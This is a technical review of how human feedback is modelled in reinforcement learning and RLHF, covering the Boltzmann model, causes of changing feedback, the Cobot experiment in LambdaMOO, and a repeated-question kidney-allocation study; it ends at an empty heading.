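# Changing behaviour and human limits in human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning

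## How people train learning systems, and the assumption that they stay the same

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which people guide a machine learning system while it learns. They rate its actions as good or bad, pick the better of two things it did, show it how to do a task, or stop it when it goes wrong. Researchers used these methods on game-playing programs and simulated robots before companies used them to help train the language models behind chatbots. Most of the methods rely on a mathematical model of the person giving the guidance. In the usual model, the person's wants and error rate never change, but real people tire, learn the task, react to the system's progress and change their minds.

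### Learning from reward, and what to do without one

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the learner (the system in training) observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes it takes the actions that brought reward more often, and the room stops swinging between hot and cold.

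The goal is a high total reward over time, so a learner that looked only at the next reward would do badly. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the discounted total reward the learner can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. A room at 67 degrees with the heater running gives no reward now but has a high value, because it will soon be warm enough.

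All of this presupposes a reward function, a rule that assigns the numbers. One line is enough for a thermostat. But what is the rule for a well-scrambled egg? Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give that example, along with cleaning a table. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well and that nobody wanted. Even a rule that works can be a poor one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) recounts how researchers at the company spent two hours writing a reward function that would make a simulated robot do a backflip. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than a version that learned from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to give. (The researchers supplied those judgements themselves, so the teachers knew exactly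 what they were after.)

That is the usual reason for putting a person in the loop. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* counts all reinforcement learning as human-in-the-loop, because people develop, evaluate and deploy even the systems that end up acting alone. In the narrower sense, the term covers only systems that learn during training from signals given by people, who are called teachers.

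### Four kinds of signal

Evaluative feedback is a judgement of how well the learner did. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people used it to train a program to play Tetris. According to the trainers' instructions for *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the teacher judged each piece's placement while the next piece was falling. The teacher pressed "p" to approve or "n" to disapprove, pressed several times to strengthen the signal, or gave no feedback. The program built a model of these key presses and always chose the move with the highest predicted approval. The teacher's feedback made early learning faster. By its third game, the program cleared about 66 lines on average, while the best program without a teacher cleared 5. Others without a teacher were still playing at random at that stage, though some of them cleared hundreds of thousands of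 lines after thousands of games.

In a comparison, the teacher chooses the better of two behaviours or outputs. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was closer to the goal. The contractors could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. Each request for feedback, called a query, took them three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. After 700 comparisons, learners performed nearly as well on a set of simulated robot tasks as learners that had the true reward function.

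A demonstration shows the learner what to do. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the learner started with several recordings of a person playing and received comparisons during training. To give a demonstration, the person has to be able to do the task. Most people can't steer a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape, but they can tell whether it is walking properly.

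The remaining kind is the intervention, in which the teacher takes over or corrects the learner while it acts. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, discuss a person who pushes a robot away or hits its off switch in a panic. The person who hits the switch could have done nothing, so the press can count as a comparison between the robot stopping where it is and carrying on. The person preferred that it stop, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do deserves a very low reward.

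### The three steps for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as raters, teachers who label or compare outputs, usually for pay.

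1. The raters wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts in all.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine of the system's own answers. Nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons. From these the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would approve of an answer.
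3. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends after that answer. The third step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the raters. The raters' mood, skill and level of boredom during ranking therefore continued to shape the system after they had stopped. Ouyang and colleagues say the steps can be repeated, with new comparisons collected on the latest policy, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only been through step 1.

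Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of cases. They agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, a figure that measures differences between people rather than change within one person. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. According to Lambert, developers now combine it with imitation of good examples and with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Human preferences still matter most for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style.

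### The Boltzmann model

To get from a choice to a reward function, a designer has to say how the two are connected. Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula covers comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, the off switch and praise. In each case the teacher picks an option c from a set, sometimes an explicit one (two clips) and sometimes an implicit one (everything the person could have demonstrated). The probability of picking c is

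P(c) = exp(b · r(c)) / Σ exp(b · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in the set, r is the teacher's reward function and b is the teacher's reliability. This is the Boltzmann model. Better options are more likely, and exponentially so. At b = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as b grows the teacher comes closer to always picking the best. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from a picture of a person who settles for "good enough". Among all patterns of choice that on average land within a given distance of the best reward, it is the one that assumes the least else.

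With only two options, A and B, dividing top and bottom by exp(b · r(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Suppose A is better than B by one unit of reward. With b = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the teacher picks A 73% of the time. With b = 3, exp(−3) is about 0.05, and the teacher's rate of picking A rises to 95%.

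Training a reward model means finding the r that makes the recorded answers most probable under the formula. Only differences in reward affect the answers, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Because b only multiplies the difference, a reliable teacher with mild preferences and an unreliable teacher with strong ones can give the same answers. Designers commonly set b to 1, so the scale of the learned r reflects both the teacher's reliability and the strength of their preferences.

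That is harmless as long as b stays constant. But suppose a rater compares A with B while fresh (b = 3) and C with D when tired (b = 1), and the true difference in each pair is one unit. A designer who has set b to 1 will recover a difference of 3 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Each pair is in the right order, but the first difference seems three times as important as the second, so a learner that has to give up one to get the other will wrongly favour the first.

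Christiano and colleagues made one adjustment for human error, assuming that a person answers 10% of queries at random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Under that assumption, nobody picks the better clip more than 95% of the time, however large the difference between the clips. But the 10% rate is the same for every contractor, from the first clip to the last.

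### What stays fixed

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a general form of the common framework. It treats feedback as a function of the person, the example that person is shown, and random noise, and it assumes that the person's desires match some reward function. The function has no term for time, earlier questions or the learner's usual behaviour. Casper and colleagues immediately add that reality departs from this framework in several ways.

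The reward function r is the first quantity assumed to be fixed. A rater who preferred short answers in March and long ones in June, equally often, will look indifferent to length in the pooled data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard model also gives all raters the same r.

Reliability b is also usually a single number. Liu and colleagues object that one person may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly, and researchers have begun to relax this assumption. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists methods that let b vary with the type of feedback, the rater's expertise or the difficulty of the question, but none that let it vary with how long the rater has been working.

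Another assumption is independence, which means that, given the two options, a person's answer does not depend on the time, the previous questions or the learner. Knox and Stone doubted this as early as 2008. They noted that trainers raise their standards as performance improves, called human reward functions "moving targets", and concluded that a learner should give recent feedback more weight. Their tips for Tetris trainers even encouraged a similar change in feedback, advising them to praise sparingly until the wanted move appeared and then reward it heavily.

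Independence would be easier to defend if people could give all their feedback in one sitting before training began. Christiano and colleagues tried a version of this, using only queries from the start of training, and the learner performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes worked out how to avoid losing points but not how to score them, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the learner improves. So the method works best when a person keeps answering queries, for between half an hour and five hours in their experiments, while the learner goes from playing badly to playing well. The person's judgement is likely to change under these conditions.

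### The case for richer models, and its price

Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that models of people must be personal, contextual and dynamic, and they call the static character of most models a major limitation. Models must be personal because a conscientious teacher judges differently from a careless one, and a novice who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to evaluate it. They must be contextual because a doctor may weigh a system's output more carefully than someone talking to a phone assistant. They must be dynamic because teacher and learner both accumulate knowledge, and the teacher's energy and motivation rise and fall.

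It is a position paper with 18 research questions and no experiments, so it shows that the standard model is false but not how much harm the error does. The paper also concedes the main argument for that model. Researchers use simple models of people because these make learning tractable, and more realistic ones "will likely make RL more difficult".

Suppose a teacher prefers A on Monday and B on Friday. Under the Boltzmann model with everything fixed, noise is the only explanation, and the calculation is straightforward. If everything can change, the same two answers could mean a slip, a tired teacher, a new preference, or a reaction to something the learner did on Wednesday. Telling these apart takes more data, or a different kind of data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which starts from the observation that one person's judgements shift with experience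 and context, gives a related formal result. A model that sees only two-way comparisons cannot adapt on the fly to a person whose reward function is new to it, even with unlimited data. The paper's remedy is to also record how long people take to answer.

Researchers used the fixed model of people to train both the backflip and InstructGPT, so its errors did not prevent either result. Some of those errors may average out as answers accumulate, but others, such as the distortion in a tired rater's scale, will not. What goes wrong, and how badly, when a person's reward function changes, their reliability falls, or their answers begin to depend on the time of day, the previous question and the learner?

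## Why feedback changes over time: six causes and one early experiment

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", meaning labels that change over time, among the common errors in preference data. It suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies. An audit can reveal that a rater's answers have changed, but the right response depends on why. Rest helps if the rater is tired, but if the rater has changed their mind, the system should learn from the new answers.

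### Six causes

Suppose a user rewards a chat program for a joke in May, then punishes it for the same joke in August. This is response instability, which means giving different answers to the same question at different times. At least six things can cause it, some by changing what the user wants and others by changing only what the user reports.

The simplest cause is random inconsistency. The user's opinion of the joke is the same in both months, but their answers vary by chance, in no particular direction. The Boltzmann model can represent only this cause, because it assumes a fixed reward function and fixed reliability.

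Under policy dependence, feedback on an action depends on how the learner usually behaves. The program mostly talked nonsense in May, so the joke was an improvement, but by August the program was usually funnier and the same joke was a disappointment. The user wanted the same thing throughout, and only the feedback changed. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people give feedback this way when they train a virtual dog.

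Fatigue is a decline in the amount or accuracy of feedback that comes from time spent on the task and goes away with rest. A tired user still likes the joke, but hits the wrong key or doesn't bother to respond. Again, only the reports change. (Large drops in accuracy may be unusual: in the image labels behind *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), 18 of 2,571 people lost more than ten percentage points between the two halves of a session.)

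Teachers also learn. As they come to understand the task, the learner or the buttons better, their feedback moves closer to what they wanted all along. Here "wanted" has to refer to the outcome a person is after, not their opinion of each step towards it. For example, a Tetris trainer who discovers that a certain move leaves a hole will start punishing that move. The trainer still wants to clear lines, but a reward model fitted to individual moves will show a change in preference.

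Preference change is a lasting change in what the person wants, and their reports change with it. Habituation, a weaker response to something because of repetition, can cause it. For example, a user who has heard a joke forty times no longer wants to hear it. Boredom that goes away after a week's break is a borderline case, because the change didn't last.

Influence is a preference change caused by the learner's own actions. As in any preference change, both what the person wants and what they report change. For example, a program that bores a user by repeating itself has influenced that user. Influence is easy to mistake for policy dependence, since the learner's behaviour alters the feedback in both cases, but only the effect of influence remains when the learner returns to its earlier behaviour.

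### Cobot

Most of these causes appeared together in an early experiment. LambdaMOO is a text-based online world, founded in 1990 and laid out as a mansion in which each room is a chat channel. From September 1999, a program called Cobot ran in its Living Room, which usually held five to twenty people. At first Cobot spoke only when someone addressed it, and its most popular feature was statistics about who interacted with whom. On 10 May 2000 its makers let it act unprompted and learn from people's reactions. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) described the first five months in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, and Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) described the program more fully in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*.

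Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the room ("It sure is quiet"), introduce two users to each other, or start a topic in one of four ways, such as reading out a sentence from the sports section of the *Boston Globe*. The other two actions started a "roll call", a local word game. If someone had said she was tired of Monica Lewinsky, another user might announce a "tired of Lewinsky" roll call, and everyone who felt the same would join in.

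Users trained Cobot with two commands, reward and punish. The ordinary LambdaMOO commands for hugging and spanking counted as weaker forms of reward and punishment. Cobot applied all feedback to its latest unprompted action, so a user who rewarded it for answering a question was, perhaps unknowingly, rewarding whatever it had last done on its own.

Isbell and colleagues gave each user a separate value function, so Cobot learned what each person would reward. When several users were in the room, it mixed the policies it had learned for them. The researchers did this partly because tastes differed and partly to stop a few enthusiasts from taking over Cobot's behaviour. Cobot also had to learn quickly from little data, fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month, because users who saw no effect from their training would soon give up.

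By 10 October Cobot had taken 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards or punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and one, whom the researchers call User M, gave it 594 times.

Cobot had too little data on most users and still chose almost at random for them, but it learned a good deal about some of its most active trainers. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for M chose them 99% of the time, compared with 22% under random choice. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the room, and the policy for S chose those 38% of the time, compared with 11% under random choice. Cobot's actual behaviour shifted towards each user's tastes whenever that user was present.

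Yet the running average of reward fell, both for all users together and for M and S separately. The total amount of feedback, counting punishments the same as rewards, also fell.

### Boredom, silence or fatigue

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline in feedback. The first is that users may have become bored, since they valued novelty and many gadgets in LambdaMOO had been exciting at first and irritating later. That would be habituation, which the researchers call "difficult to quantify" in such a complex setting. The second is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they felt no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. The evidence is that M and S gave less and less feedback even though Cobot had learned what they liked. On this account, what users wanted never changed, and the decline is a kind of policy dependence.

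The total amount of feedback helps a little in choosing between these explanations. If roll calls had started to irritate users, they should have switched from rewarding roll calls to punishing them, and the average would have fallen while the amount held up. Both fell, which fits users falling silent better than users becoming irritated, though mild boredom also leads to silence.

Fatigue is also hard to exclude. Users visited the Living Room intermittently over five months, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off between visits. But User M had given feedback nearly 600 times and may have become tired of doing it. MacGlashan and colleagues note that either policy dependence or a tired trainer could explain why feedback tapered off in several other studies. Across all users, feedback may also have declined because people tried out the new commands in May and then moved on, without any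 change in their tastes.

One way to test whether M was satisfied or weary would have been to remove M's learned preferences from Cobot for a week. M would have started rewarding roll calls again if satisfied, but not if weary. The researchers don't report this test, a control group or a planned break.

Whether boredom looks like a change of preference depends partly on what the learner keeps track of. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had been several in a row, or when Cobot kept reusing the same one. Someone who saw only O's reactions, without that context, might conclude that O had stopped liking roll calls. But Cobot recorded whether it had already used a text, and with that information, a constant preference for fresh roll calls over stale ones could explain O's reactions.

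### Why average reward is a poor measure

Isbell and colleagues concluded that a rising average reward, the standard sign that reinforcement learning is working, is inadequate and perhaps inappropriate when the reward comes from people, because tastes change and satisfied people stop responding.

Policy dependence makes the argument stronger. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

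A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as usual. V(s) is the average of Q over the learner's actions in that state, weighted by how often it takes each one. The advantage is positive for an action that is better than the learner's average and negative for one that is worse. Feedback of this kind therefore averages zero over the learner's own actions at every level of skill.

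Suppose a good joke is worth 10 and a bad one 0, and the teacher scores each joke against the learner's usual standard. A beginner tells good jokes half the time, so its usual standard is 5. It gets +5 for a good joke and −5 for a bad one, which average to 0. An expert tells good jokes 90% of the time, so its usual standard is 9. It gets +1 for a good joke and −9 for a bad one, and the average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The average reward stays at 0 even though the learner has become much better, while the average size of the feedback, ignoring signs, drops from 5 to 1.8. Cobot's users didn't follow this formula exactly, since their average reward was above zero, but the amount of feedback they gave did shrink, as the formula predicts.

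More feedback doesn't necessarily mean better training. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of 51 people who trained programs to play Tetris. Trainers who saw a graph of their program's uncertainty about its moves gave the most feedback of any group, but their programs played worse than those of trainers who saw no graph.

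Instead of using the average, Isbell and colleagues checked whether Cobot had learned to choose the actions that each user rewarded most. The match was close for M and S, which is good evidence that Cobot learned from the feedback it received. But the match doesn't show that M and S were happier in October than in May, because the policy and the measure used to judge it come from the same rewards. Comparing an old learner with a new one side by side, as was done with GPT-3 and InstructGPT, avoids much of this problem because the rater judges both by the same day's standards.

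### Conflicting findings since Cobot

Later research disagrees about why positive feedback falls. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) reports that people tend to give less feedback over time, and that less of it is positive. It also reports that people give more positive feedback when they notice the learner improving, but gradually withdraw praise as the learner adopts what they are teaching. These last two findings leave it unclear whether a better learner gets more praise or less.

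Both could be true of the same teacher. If people praise progress, praise will rise while the learner is improving and fade once it has learned the task. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports this pattern in all four groups of trainers, with the amount of feedback rising early in training and then dropping dramatically. Fatigue alone would not explain the rise.

The clearest evidence of fading praise comes from *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015). Its 37 teachers gave smaller, though still positive, rewards for correct steps as a simulated pupil improved. The researchers suggest that some teachers were weaning the pupil off rewards. However, every teacher saw the same scripted behaviour in the same order, so the pupil's skill rose with the teachers' time on the task. Fatigue could therefore have contributed to the smaller rewards.

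Arzate Cruz and Igarashi discuss all of this under the heading of user fatigue. They cite the Cobot experiment there too, although the Cobot paper attributes the change in feedback to boredom and satisfaction.

Silence is especially hard to interpret. Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) point out that some trainers withhold reward to signal failure, while others withhold punishment to signal that the agent is doing well. The trainer may also have left, which *DQN-TAMER* (2018) includes in its model of human feedback.

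Newer and richer data have not settled the matter. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used feedback from 50 people who scored learners continuously for five or ten minutes per game. Similar behaviour often got very different scores, which Ji and Chen attribute to rising expectations. But their plots, which group similar behaviour and colour it by score, don't show when the person gave each score, so random inconsistency would produce the same pattern. Their remedy doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because it compares only behaviour from the same five seconds and assumes that a person's standards hold steady for that long.

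### Tests that could separate the causes

The table assumes that a teacher's feedback on the same behaviour has changed between the start and the end of training. Each cell shows what we would expect to see if the given cause were the only one at work. "Preference change" means change caused by something other than the learner, such as the news or a new job, so boredom with the learner's repetitions belongs under "Influence".

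| Test | Random inconsistency | Policy dependence | Fatigue | Teacher's learning | Preference change | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a question early, midway and late | Scatter, no trend | Answers follow the learner's skill | More errors or gaps later on | Answers shift, then settle | Answers shift | Answers shift |
| Give the teacher a rest | No effect | No effect | Feedback recovers | No effect | No effect | No effect, though boredom may lift |
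| Bring in a fresh rater | Same scatter | Differs from the teacher until the rater knows the learner | More, or more accurate, feedback | Resembles the teacher's early answers | Resembles the teacher's early answers | Resembles the teacher's early answers |
| Replay the learner's early behaviour for a while | No effect | Early feedback returns | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect, unless the influence wears off |
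| Show early and late behaviour in random order | No trend | No trend over time | Decline with time on task | Shift with practice | Shift remains | Shift depends on what the teacher saw first |
| Compare a group that does similar work without the learner | Same scatter | No shift | Same decline | Same shift, if the practice is similar | Same shift | No shift |

One fresh rater's feedback is not enough to show anything, because people disagree with one another to begin with. Several fresh raters are needed, and their main use is to check whether the learner itself has become worse. If it has, they will agree with the dissatisfied teacher.

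Replays and random order both rely on recordings, and a 2012 experiment suggests that people don't treat a recording differently from a live learner. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues told 27 people that they were teaching a Tetris program and 30 that they were critiquing a recording of one. Both groups gave feedback about equally often, and the programs learned about equally well.

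The same researchers had some people train a program designed to play worse whenever their feedback became less frequent. A control group trained a program that copied the lapses of a partner's program from the first group, so its bad moves had nothing to do with their own feedback. Any difference between the groups would therefore come from the program's reacting to its trainer. Across all trainers, there was no significant difference in how often they gave feedback. Among those whose programs played well, the trainers of the reactive program gave the most feedback, but there were only ten of them, and their lead over trainers whose programs were not designed to play badly was marginal. Even a solid result would have shown only an effect on what people report, not on what they want.

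Even with all six tests, some pairs of causes can't be separated. The hardest pair is the teacher's own learning and a change in the teacher's preferences, since both produce a lasting shift that neither rest nor replay undoes. In Tetris, a researcher can check whether the teacher's new answers lead to more cleared lines. There is no such check for the style of a chatbot's answers, so it is very hard to tell whether a teacher has learned to recognise good writing or now likes a different kind of writing.

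Fatigue and habituation both build up with repetition and may both lift after a break. Changing the material can help tell them apart, because a new kind of joke revives a bored user's interest but not a tired user's. Comparisons alone also can't distinguish a tired rater from one whose preferences have become milder, since the two look the same in the Boltzmann model. A rest will distinguish them if the change in preferences is lasting.

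If a test on a teacher who has met the learner doesn't vary what the learner does, it can't distinguish the learner's influence from other causes of preference change. The surest way to separate them is to compare the teacher with a group that never met the learner, but such a group is hard to find on a public system. Everyone in LambdaMOO's Living Room saw Cobot's roll calls, whether or not they ever typed "reward" or "punish". People in other rooms might have served as a comparison, but they had chosen to be somewhere else and so may have already differed from those in the Living Room.

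## Inconsistent answers to the same question

Suppose ten raters compare the same two chatbot answers, and five choose A while five choose B. The raters may have stable preferences that differ, or none of them may have much of a preference, in which case all ten might choose differently tomorrow. The votes look the same either way, and the surest way to find out is to ask the same people again.

Inconsistency in one person's answers is easy to confuse with settled differences of taste between people, because an inconsistent rater will also disagree with colleagues. If two raters have identical tastes but each independently departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, they will agree on only about 75% of comparisons. This is the chance that both give the usual answer (0.85 × 0.85) plus the chance that both depart from it (0.15 × 0.15). InstructGPT's raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons,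 so in principle response instability could explain nearly all of their disagreement.

A lasting change of preference also produces different answers, but the order of the answers helps identify it. Someone who answers A, A, A, B, B, B has probably changed their mind, while A, B, B, A, B, A looks more like indecision.

### The kidney study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put repeated questions to several hundred people. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. Eight facts described each patient, including years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. A session had 60 of these comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The researchers invited people to five sessions, which were on average 45 hours apart. Of 1,410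 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. (Those who stayed and passed the attention checks may well be more careful than the average rater.)

Six scenarios came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the left-right position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. In the two easiest scenarios, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, two facts favoured each patient and four were tied. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient.

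Keswani and colleagues calculated what share of each person's answers to a scenario matched the choice that person made more often. On average, people changed their answer about 6 to 20% of the time. They were much more consistent on the two easy scenarios than on the four with evenly balanced facts.

This measure makes inconsistent people look slightly more consistent than they are. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six answers would still match their own more frequent choice about 66% of the time. The measure also pools answers from the same half hour with answers from different days, so on its own it can't distinguish a person who wavers from one who changed their mind after the second session.

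### Did the reasoning change too?

To look for changes in how people decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session, estimating how much weight the person put on each fact. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often both models predicted the same choice, corrected for chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

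The longer the gap between two sessions, the less their models agreed. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but it is better evidence of real change than the repeated scenarios are. Any two sessions' models will disagree somewhat because each is based on sixty noisy answers, but chance errors alone should cause about as much disagreement after two days as after eight.

Splitting the participants at the median of each measure gave four groups. The two largest were the 147 people who were stable on both measures and the 153 who were unstable on both. Another 49 gave steady answers while their models shifted, and 55 gave unsteady answers while their models stayed stable.

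The researchers also trained AI models to predict answers withheld from training. For neural networks each trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but this model did worse than the individual networks in every group.

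Some of that gap is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer to a question 20% of the time, a perfect model of their usual answers will be wrong 20% of the time. More worryingly, predictions for the doubly unstable group got worse over time. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, and its errors rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was significant for three of the four sessions they trained on and narrowly missed significance for the fourth. A constant level of noise would not cause such a rise, although growing carelessness would.

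### What choices don't reveal about motives

People with stable answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case a designer should discount their later answers. Another possibility is that practice taught them what they cared about, which would make the later answers the better guide. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations but can't tell which is right, because they recorded what people chose and not why their reasoning changed.

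The doubly unstable group is just as ambiguous. These participants used many facts in every session and kept changing the weights. They may not have formed a view yet, may have judged every case on its own merits, or may have answered without much thought. The correlation of 0.74 between session number and weight change in this group is also less striking than it looks, because the measure of weight change is a running total, which can never fall.

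Participants who finished all five sessions described their strategy and ranked the facts by importance, but only once, at the end, so their descriptions can't explain changes along the way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Reasons would help to show whether a person has two conflicting preferences at all, though not which one should count. The participants were also members of the public making decisions about imaginary patients over little more than a week. Doctors making real decisions might be steadier, and anyone might change more over a year.

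### Why inconsistency is not pure noise

Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is more than random noise, because it was higher for scenarios that a person found difficult, for people who weighed many facts, and when people took longer to answer. The link with difficulty rules out a single error rate for every question, but it is weak evidence against random noise, since the Boltzmann model also predicts more inconsistency when options are closer in reward. With reliability b set to 1, a person who departs from their usual answer 6% of the time is choosing between options about 2.8 units of reward apart, while a 20% rate corresponds to options about 1.4 units apart.

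Differences between people are harder for the standard model to explain. People who weighed more facts were less consistent, even after the researchers accounted for difficulty. Individuals still varied a good deal after that, so no single value of b can fit everyone.

Inconsistency can also hide a bias. For example, an unsure rater might tend to choose whatever is on the left. If the researchers shuffle the positions, as they did in the kidney study, this habit shows up as inconsistent answers. If they always show the same pair in the same positions, the rater looks perfectly consistent, even though the answers may not be accurate.

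Collecting more labels for the same question helps when raters make random mistakes, but it can make the result worse when they share a bias. Suppose raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, independently of one another. The majority of five raters will be right 94% of the time, and the majority of eleven 99% of the time. If a shared preference for long answers lowers each rater's rate to 40%, the majority of five will be right 32% of the time and the majority of eleven only 25%, even though more labels make the result look more certain.

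Collecting more labels can fail to show which option is better on average, even when no rater is biased. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by one unit and 30% prefer B by four units. On average, B is better by half a unit. But under the Boltzmann model with b = 1, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group picks A 2% of the time, so A wins about 52% of all votes. A strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one, because nobody can pick B more than 100% of the time. With a million labels, the estimate of that 52% would be very precise, and A would still come out ahead. One person whose preference varied from day to day in the same proportions would produce the same data.

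Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, simulated groups with mixed preferences. Adding labels at first improved estimates of the average preference made from choices alone, but the estimates then stopped improving at what they call a bias floor.

### When the model of the person is wrong

A designer who assumes random noise where there is bias will infer the wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how wrong the reward will be when a learner infers it from demonstrations. They measured the error in the assumed model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

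Their worst-case result is that, in tasks with a continuous range of actions, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the assumed model is arbitrarily close to the truth. In a version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the only choice in the data is 0.7. The learner infers that this person likes high numbers. But suppose that people who like low numbers are also unusually drawn to numbers extremely close to 0.7. This range is so narrow that it barely affects their behaviour overall, so the assumed model is almost exactly right. The one observed choice falls inside the range, however, so the learner infers the wrong reward.

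Real people are unlikely to have quirks exactly where the data happen to fall. Hong and colleagues therefore added an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, they proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person.

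The constant c is large when a small change in the reward would make the person's behaviour much less likely. If people would behave nearly the same way under very different rewards, c is close to zero and the formula allows large errors. Otherwise, halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems, and Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the formula in such cases could cause disastrous errors that nobody notices.

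They simulated people who planned too little ahead, underestimated chance or were still learning the task, and found that small errors in the model of the person led to only small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from these flights, and it did so more accurately as the researchers changed its model of the players from a near-perfect pilot to something closer to the real, clumsy ones. But in all of these tests the unknown reward was a single number, such as the pad's position, and a reward model for chatbot answers has to capture far more.

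*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) examined larger errors and found worse results. It simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner that assumed these people made only random errors could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid of squares walks to a nearby reward because a bigger one is too far away to notice. The learner assumes that the person saw both, and infers that the distant reward can't be much bigger. Seeing the person make the same trip again would make the learner more confident in this mistake.

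These results are consistent with those of Hong and colleagues, whose formula guarantees a small error only when the model of the person is nearly right. Chan and colleagues also found that the model needn't be perfect. A learner given the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that treated the person's errors as noise. All of this was in simulation, where each person had one known bias. Real people have several at once, and the designer isn't told which ones.

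### Simulated teachers

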